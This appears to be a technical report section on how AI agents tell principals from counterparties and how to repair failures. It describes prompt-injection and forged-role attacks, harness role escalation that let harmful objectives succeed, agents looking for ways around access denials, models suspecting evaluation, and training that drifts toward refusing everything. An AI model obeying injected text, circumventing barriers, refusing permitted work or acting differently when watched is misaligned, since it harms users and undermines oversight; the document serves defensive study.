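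Neither study involved an assistant choosing among its principals. To test this directly, a researcher could give three people equal authority and fixed requests, then run each conversation three times so that each person speaks once in each position. If the assistant follows requests made in one position more often, it is giving that position extra weight.

### When every instruction carries a rank

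An application could also write each instruction's rank beside it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested whether models can use such ranks. Their prompts label instructions with privilege numbers and include the rule that the lower number wins in a conflict. The 853 tasks have up to 12 levels, with ranks assigned at random so that a model can't infer an instruction's authority from its position.

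The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 per cent. Half of the tasks involve coding, and GPT-5.4 passed 60.9 per cent of those. This implies that it passed only about 18 per cent of the other half, in which models play roles such as a therapist or a coding assistant.

One coding task shows why visible ranks are not enough. The model must write a short function while following 12 style instructions, which include these:

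| Privilege | Instruction | Should the model follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Variable names have at least three characters | Yes |
| 5 | Variable names have at least five characters | Yes |
| 8 | Variable names have one character | No, it conflicts with 3 and 5 |
| 9 | Use full type hints | Yes |
| 12 | Use no type hints | No, it conflicts with 9 |

The model should follow instruction 9 but not instruction 8, even though 8 ranks higher, because a higher-ranked instruction contradicts 8 but none contradicts 9. The model therefore has to work out which instructions conflict, compare ranks only within each conflict, and write code that satisfies every instruction that hasn't been overridden. It would fail if it followed only the top-ranked instruction, or every instruction above some cut-off rank.

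The scoring is also strict. In each coding task, six instructions remain in force, and one mistake fails the whole task. GPT-5.4 got the style right in 67.9 per cent of coding tasks. If its mistakes were independent, it would have followed each instruction correctly about 94 per cent of the time, since $0.94^6$ is about 0.69. This partly explains why the scores look so much worse than Yang and colleagues' scores for choosing requests, which give partial credit. Strict scoring still makes sense if a single wrong decision could expose private data.

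The tasks are difficult partly because they require reasoning. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks rose from 15.5 per cent with no reasoning to 60.9 per cent at its high reasoning setting. Newer models were not clearly better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.5 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 50.4 per cent, although Zhang and colleagues had to run those two with more random sampling.

The way the ranks were written also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a format in which larger numbers take priority, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 percentage points on the coding tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8. In another test, they changed the numbers slightly but kept their order, which should not affect a model that uses only the order. The change reversed the pass or fail result in 16.4 per cent of GPT-5.4's tasks. Random variation between runs probably explains only a small part of this, because the result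 of the code's functional tests, which don't depend on the ranks, changed in only 3 per cent of tasks.

Accuracy also fell when Zhang and colleagues increased the number of levels from 6 to 12, by 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the longer prompts also had more instructions and more conflicts, so the extra levels may not have caused the drop. The role-playing tasks are weaker evidence in general because language models wrote both the added instructions and the checks for them, and a person who reviewed 100 of the checks found 81 clearly faithful to the instruction.

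All of this assumes that a trusted party assigns the ranks. If users can type the tags themselves, anyone can claim privilege 1. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) instead proposes that software outside the model decide who has permission and whose instructions come first.

### Telling a principal from a counterparty

A counterparty, such as the seller when an agent buys something for its user, should have no say over the agent's goals. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents get good results for their user when a counterparty wants the opposite. The agent schedules a meeting in one setting and buys a product in the other.

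The benchmark has two measures. Outcome optimality is the share of the available value that the agent secures for its user. If the buyer would pay up to 100 dollars and the seller would accept as little as 60, a buyer's agent that agrees to a price of 90 scores (100 − 90) / (100 − 60) = 0.25. Due diligence is how often the agent's choices match those of a simple program that gathers information, opens with a good offer for its user and concedes only when better options have run out. This second measure helps distinguish skill from luck, since a careless agent sometimes gets a good offer.

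The four models tested completed nearly all their tasks but often got poor results. When buying, they scored at or near zero on outcome optimality, meaning the seller captured almost all the value. They did better at scheduling, though Microsoft Research says they still fell below the midpoint on average. It also says Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.5 on both measures in 90 per cent of scheduling tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement unless the two cover different prompts. Telling the agents explicitly to pursue their user's interests raised GPT-5.4's outcome scores by 0.21 for scheduling and 0.12 for buying, but GPT-4.1 barely improved.

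An agent that wrongly counted the seller as a second principal could produce similar results. At any price $p$ between 60 and 100 dollars, the buyer gains $100 - p$ and the seller gains $p - 60$. These gains always add up to 40 dollars, so an agent that weighted them equally would have no reason to bargain.

But for most of the models, weak bargaining is the more likely explanation. In roughly 90 per cent of buying tasks, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash negotiated diligently and still got a poor price. Such diligence would be unexpected from an agent that doesn't care who wins. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on both diligence and price in 95 per cent of tasks, so its results fit either explanation. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) offers a third explanation, that agreeableness and eagerness for consensus help in ordinary assistance but make an agent easy to exploit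 when it represents someone.

The counterparty also made the first proposal in every task, so the agents may have been deferring to whoever opened. In an earlier Microsoft simulation, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93 per cent of the time. A tester could separate these influences by choosing at random who opens and comparing the agent with a scripted negotiator, since opening can help any bargainer. The tester should also ask the agent which of two prices its user would prefer. If it answers correctly but still accepts the seller's price without arguing, it probably knows which party it represents and needs to get better at bargaining.

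## Choosing repairs and checking what each leaves open

A developer who finds that an agent follows the wrong party can change the episodes it trains on, the priorities that training rewards, the way its input marks sources, the software around the model, or what the agent does when it is unsure. Each repair makes the agent depend on something new, which may be another proxy for authority.

### Varying the cues in training

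The most direct repair keeps a readable sign of authority on the principal and varies everything else. The principal stands nearer than the other party in some episodes and further away in others, speaks first or last, writes formally or casually, and changes colour or name. For a language model, the developer moves the same request between roles, positions and styles. Wang and colleagues' swapped examples were a repair of this kind and helped Llama more than any other change in that study.

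How the developer varies the cues matters as much as how many there are. Suppose place, order, style and appearance all identify the principal, and the developer makes one of them misleading at a time. An agent that follows the majority of the four cues is always right, because at least three point to the principal, so it never needs the sign of authority. If the developer instead sets each cue by a separate coin toss, the four together carry no information about who the principal is, and any rule based on them alone is right half the time.

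Neither schedule affects a fifth cue that nobody listed. If every principal in the training data happens to write in English and some of the other parties don't, the agent can still use language to pick out the principal whenever the parties' languages differ. If the principal's messages are always longer than everyone else's, length identifies the principal in every episode, and training gives the agent no reason to prefer the sign of authority to length.

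A developer can estimate how likely the main agent is to have learned an unlisted cue by training four more agents, each with a different known cue held fixed. If all four learn to follow their fixed cue, the main agent has probably picked up an unlisted one in the same way. If none do, there is some reason to hope that the main agent has learned to look for the sign of authority.

Varied training needs more episodes and discards information that may be useful. In the badge example, the developer would give up two percentage points of accuracy in training so that the agent keeps working when speaking order stops being informative.

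### Training on the instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy and a way to train it into GPT-3.5. For instructions that agreed, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across several messages and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. A later reconstruction by Wang and colleagues suggests that such data can also teach a model to refuse regardless of who is speaking.

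OpenAI's more recent method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and a program scores them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the intended behaviour as a process of elimination. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible replies and $C_i$ the set of replies that satisfy the role ranked $i$. Going down the ranks,

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

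If the system message specifies valid JSON (a structured data format), the user asks for French, and a tool result contains an instruction to write plain prose, the model should return valid JSON containing French text. The model follows the user's instruction because it is compatible with the system message, and ignores the tool result's instruction because plain prose isn't valid JSON.

Taken literally, this rule would let an agent follow a web page's request to send an extra email, because the request contradicts nothing the user said. The agent also needs the separate rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* that tool output has no authority by default.

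Each training task has a fixed high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program that checks the reply. A second model writes the low-ranking message. It tests a draft on the current version of the model in training and revises it based on the result, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. The tasks are deliberately easy, so a failure usually reflects the conflict between the instructions rather than the difficulty of the task.

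Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way. Its average score across 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, but the separate results are more informative:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal set of injected instructions | 44% | 100% |
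| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injections | 88% | 91% |
| Chat replies compared with those of o1, an older model | 71% wins | 66% wins |

The model got better at ranking users below everybody else but no better at ranking developers below the system. This may be because it learned to distrust the user role instead of learning the whole order. The last row shows that it also did worse in ordinary chat, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 46 to 40 per cent.

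The model also resisted a held-out form of impersonation better than before, in which low-ranking text contains a fake system message that gives the attacker authority. This is useful evidence about forged roles, but it doesn't cover a stranger who takes the owner's display name, because the stranger and the owner would both write under the user role.

In this kind of training, a model can take the shortcut of refusing everything. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues added tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. For example, the system message may give the model a password and state that it isn't confidential. When they left these tasks out, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, so a developer who looked only at robustness would have wrongly chosen the model trained without them. That model's score for avoiding needless refusals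 fell from 95.0 to 83.1 per cent, and its helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and offered a bounty for success. The attackers, who could refine their attempts, succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained one. Adding a second check, in which the model reviewed its own replies for violations, reduced this to 7.1 per cent. An attacking model that trained against a frozen copy of the repaired model kept improving, so the repair makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

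*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses a similar approach, building its conflicts from a public set of formatting instructions. Guo and colleagues, who propose a competing method, object that its attacks are fixed and that it is more prone to needless refusals.

Both methods teach a model to rank a few roles by authority. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best model passed fewer than half of the tasks even when every instruction had an explicit privilege number, so a longer ranking needs its own training and tests.

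### Current figures on injected instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a success rate of 99.79 per cent against injected instructions in third-party content, up from 96.23 per cent, which reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 18. Astra scored 99.99 per cent on direct conflicts between roles. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI had already used to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI continued this approach when training Astra, so the tests probably resemble Astra's training.

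Attacks from outside OpenAI succeeded more often. Gray Swan, a security company, collects attacks in public competitions and estimates how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. OpenAI published Gray Swan's results for Astra. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports the results released with Claude Opus 5 in July.

| Model | Results published with Opus 5 | Results published with Astra |
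|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |

Sol has a different score in each column, so the two sets of tests must differ, and we can't use the table to compare Astra with Opus 5. Within each column, the newer model is clearly better.

A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in about 38 per cent of cases ($1 - 0.969^{15}$), but the reported figure is 20.0 per cent. The weakness is therefore probably concentrated in certain scenarios, and a developer whose application resembles one of those faces a higher risk than the average.

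Safeguards outside the model can affect how often attacks succeed more than the model itself does. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The true rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

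Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests. Resistance to strangers' instructions and refusal of a user's harmful ones can evidently change in different directions, so a tester needs to measure both. Smaller models are improving at resisting injections too, according to Pogorelec's (2026) article on Claude Haiku 5.5, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

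These figures mostly concern hostile text in tool results. In Lia and Dipta's tests, Astra still acted on 29 per cent of the ordinary messages it read from other people. An agent trained against attacks may learn to recognise hostility rather than who has authority, so it could still follow a polite request from the wrong person. Hostile wording is therefore the most likely next proxy after this repair.

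### Marking the source on every token

With role tags alone, the model has to carry the source of a message forward to each word. In *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed marking every token. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it does anything else. Their method learns one further list for each role and adds it:

$$x_t = E(\text{token}_t) + S(\text{role}_t)$$

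Here $E$ gives the usual embedding and $S$ gives the role embedding. The first layer therefore receives different numbers for the word "send" in a user message than in a web page, however far the word is from the nearest tag. The software sets the role, so nobody can forge it by typing. Wang and colleagues' position-enhanced fine-tuning marks roles in much the same way, but uses position numbers.

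Wu and colleagues reported that accuracy under attack rose by up to about 16 per cent on one benchmark and 19 per cent on another. In *ASIDE* (2025), Zverev and colleagues rotate the embeddings of data instead of adding to them. In two dimensions, a 90-degree rotation turns $(3, 1)$ into $(-1, 3)$, which has the same length but a perpendicular direction. They found that the rotation separated instructions from data better and made models more resistant to injections, even without safety training.

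To add the mark, the developer has to change the model's input layer and retrain the model, which customers of a hosted model cannot do. Even then, the model may not use the mark. If user text always sounds like user text in training, style predicts the role as well as the mark does, and the model can go on relying on style. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they found that letting training adjust the tags themselves hardly helped. The mark should therefore come with training in which style often doesn't match the source.

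Nor can a mark for "user" separate an owner from a visitor when both write under that role.

### Credentials and access control

A login or a fixed account ID establishes who sent a message without relying on the model's judgement. Ash had no such ID on record for Chris. The application can check the ID against its records and pass only the result to the model.

The tools for this are unevenly developed. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources on identity for AI agents and found that authentication, or checking who someone is, is the most mature part. Authorization, or checking what that party may do, works for simple cases. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where people let an app see their calendar, handles one step of delegation well but has no adequate way to follow a task passed from one agent to a second and then to a third. The review also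 cites a figure of 45.6 per cent for organisations that run agents on shared keys. When several agents use one key, a log can't show which of them acted or for whom.

Most of these standards identify the agent to other systems but don't identify the people who instruct it. A company that adopts them still needs its own record of who owns each agent and what everyone else may ask it to do.

Verifying someone's identity also doesn't establish that they have authority to make a given request. Aditya, for example, used a genuine account to ask Ash for other people's mail. An owner might want to let colleagues book meetings through an agent but not read the owner's messages, so the record has to specify which actions each person may take and on which data. It may also need a time limit, since a colleague who covers for the owner during a holiday should lose that access afterwards.

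*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, software that enforces such rules. The developer labels each agent, tool and database. SEAgent tracks how information moves between them and checks each path against the rules to decide whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. This is mandatory access control, meaning the agent cannot waive the rules, however persuasive a message is.

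In one example, guests in a smart home may leave messages, but only the owner may have the front door opened. Ji and colleagues tested a model trained with SecAlign, a defence that Li and colleagues also examined, by putting the owner's request and a guest's hostile text into the same input. The guest could still often get the door opened. A rule outside the model can prevent a guest's message from opening the door, however the model identifies the speaker.

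No attack in the benchmarks succeeded against SEAgent, which completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools from each other, completed up to 34 per cent fewer. But Ji and colleagues assume the tools are trustworthy, and results on public benchmarks are weak evidence that SEAgent would stop attackers who study its rules.

Their definition of escalation has a deeper problem. It covers any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's request, but they concede that nobody usually knows this set in advance, so the developer's rules can only approximate it. For example, a rule that lets an agent send email for its owner does not distinguish emails that serve the owner from emails that serve someone who has persuaded the agent.

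The rules must also hold when the agent itself tries to get around them. OpenAI tested agents that had just met a barrier, such as a message denying access. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent, although most of the cases were low-stakes. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its documentation for managed agents, does not count the model's behaviour as a security control and advises limiting network access to the destinations the agent needs.

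After this repair, the account can become a proxy for authority. Anyone using the owner's unlocked laptop has the right ID, and an agent that learns to treat "verified" as "authorised" will give a verified colleague too much authority.

### When the software assigns the wrong role

The program that runs a model as an agent, often called a harness, assigns a role to each piece of text. Training a model to respect roles helps only if the harness assigns them correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that harnesses often assign them incorrectly.

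The problem arises when a harness builds a new input from old material. For example, a main agent may read a file, which arrives as tool output, and then pass part of the work to a second agent. The harness presents that task to the second agent as a user message. Any text from the file that the task includes has then moved up from the tool role to the user role, and the new input doesn't record where it came from. Saved goals and scheduled tasks can have the same effect, because the harness later sends them to the agent as if the user had just typed them.

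He et al. tried 13 harmful objectives on six coding agents. When the text stayed at the tool level, three known kinds of attack achieved none of the objectives on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, and at most seven on any of the other three. When the harness raised the text to the user level, all 13 succeeded on all six agents within ten attempts. Among attempts in which the text was raised, the average success rate was 97.3 per cent.

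Some of these products have a second model that reviews risky actions. In one case, the reviewer correctly rated an action as high risk but approved it anyway, citing an explicit request that the user had never made. Both models had correctly read the roles assigned to the messages, but those assignments were wrong.

The comparison changes more than the role, because the second agent also starts without the history that might have made the first one suspicious. However, saved goals and scheduled tasks produced the same 13 out of 13 in the four cases that He and colleagues tried, so the role is the likelier explanation. They used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models might check more carefully what a user message asks for. But a model trained to follow roles more faithfully will also do so when the role is wrong, so hierarchy training by itself could make this failure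 worse.

He and colleagues' main experiments don't test a fix, but their definition suggests one. Let $P(c)$ be the level at which text $c$ first entered the system and $P'(c)$ the level at which the harness later presents it. The harness should guarantee that

$$P'(c) \le P(c)$$

The safe authority level for text that draws on several sources is the lowest level among those sources. Under this strict rule, when a main agent reads a web page and then writes a task for a second agent, the whole task drops to the tool level, and the second agent has no instruction to obey. The harness could instead pass on the user's original words at the user level and everything else as data.

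Another option is to give the second agent narrower authority than the first. Otsuka and colleagues describe this principle for credentials, where each step of delegation may reduce the permitted actions but never extend them. If the user only asked the first agent to set up a project, no later agent should be able to send the user's files elsewhere, whatever instructions it receives.

### Asking when the cues conflict

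An agent that remains unsure can ask its owner or decline. Suppose a request is worth 10 if the person making it has authority. Serving somebody without authority costs 200 if the request is for a salary file and 5 if it is for a meeting room. Asking the owner costs 1 in delay and interruption, and the owner always answers correctly. Declining is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of authority at 95 per cent, the average values are:

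| Request | Act at once | Ask the owner | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a meeting room | 9.25 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Send the salary file | −0.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

The agent should book the room and ask about the file. In general, let $p$ be the chance of authority, $B$ the benefit of serving the right person, $L$ the loss from serving the wrong one and $c$ the cost of asking. Asking is best when

$$\frac{c}{B} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

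For the salary file, this means any chance between 10 and 99.5 per cent. For the room, the upper limit is 80 per cent.

Owners don't always answer correctly, though. Exame notes that Anthropic recognises that constant requests for confirmation tire people and make them pay less attention to what they approve. If the owner approves 30 per cent of illegitimate requests without reading them, asking about the file is worth 9.5 − 0.05 × 0.3 × 200 − 1 = 5.5 instead of 8.5. The agent should then decline requests it would previously have asked about whenever the chance of authority is below about 87 per cent. An agent that asks about everything can cause this inattention, so it should save its questions for requests that could do serious harm.

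The agent also has to send its question through a channel that only the owner controls. If the question goes back to an impostor, who will approve the action, asking is worth −1.5, which is worse than acting at once.

OpenAI has tested a written policy that tells agents when to get the user's approval. In simulated office work, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, and its rate of data leaks did not fall (4.3 per cent without the policy, 4.5 per cent with it). The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but they were not designed to test agents on rival principals.

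Asking fails as a repair if the agent doesn't realise it should be unsure. An agent that relies on a proxy might put the chance of authority at 99.9 per cent when the true figure is 50. It then calculates an average loss from mistakes of only 0.2, so it sends the salary file without asking. The true average value of sending the file is −95. For serious requests, the surrounding software should therefore trigger the question regardless of the agent's confidence, for instance whenever the sender's account is not the owner's.

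### Matching repairs to failures

No single repair covers every way of serving the wrong party, and the last column lists what to look for after each.

| Repair | Injected instruction | Impersonation | Known person without authority | Text in too high a role | Likely next proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied training | Partly | Partly | If episodes include it | No | Any cue left unvaried |
| Hierarchy training | Strongly | Forged roles only | No | No, may worsen it | Hostile wording, distrust of users |
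| Role marks on tokens | Partly | Forged roles only | No | No | Style that still matches the mark |
| Verified accounts | No | Yes, if the account is secure | No | No | "Verified" read as "authorised" |
| Access rules | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Yes, where a rule applies | Limit the damage | Whatever the labels record |
| Tracking of origin | Keeps its low rank | No | No | Yes | The recorded origin |
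| Asking the owner | If the agent notices | Yes, on a separate channel | Yes | If the question reaches a person | The agent's own confidence |

For an agent with access to private data or money, verified accounts, access rules and tracking where inputs come from should come first, because they don't depend on what the model has learned. Training then reduces how often the agent tries something the rules have to stop, and helps with the many requests that no rule covers. None of these repairs settles a disagreement between two people who both have authority.

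### An acceptance procedure

After a repair, a developer should run these tests on both the old agent and the new one.

1. Repeat the cue-conflict tests, and vary account, role, position, style and type of task independently. The effect of real authority should rise, and the effect of every cue should fall towards zero. If the old cue loses its effect and another gains one, the agent has exchanged proxies. With open weights, role probes can serve as a further check.
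2. Transfer ownership to another person in the agent's records and change nothing else. An agent that still serves the previous owner is following something other than the record.
3. Have the owner make the same requests that the agent refuses from strangers. If refusals rise equally for both, the agent has learned to avoid a kind of request or wording.
4. Ask somebody who did not build the training data to choose a new cue, such as language, message length or an unfamiliar app, and vary it. A large effect means that the agent has learned a cue nobody thought to vary.
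5. Put harmless, recognisable text in a tool result and follow it through delegation, memory and scheduled tasks. If it ever reappears in a higher role, the software needs fixing before the other results can count.
6. Let people and automated attackers adapt to the repaired agent over a fixed number of attempts. Report the success rate for one attempt and for all of them, with safeguards on and off. If attacks fail but polite requests from the wrong person succeed, the agent is probably relying on hostile wording.
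7. Compare the results with logs from real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If an agent checks authority carefully in tests and less carefully in the logs, the look of a test has become its cue.

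The developer should rerun the procedure whenever the model, chat template or harness changes, since any of these can change which cues reach the agent.
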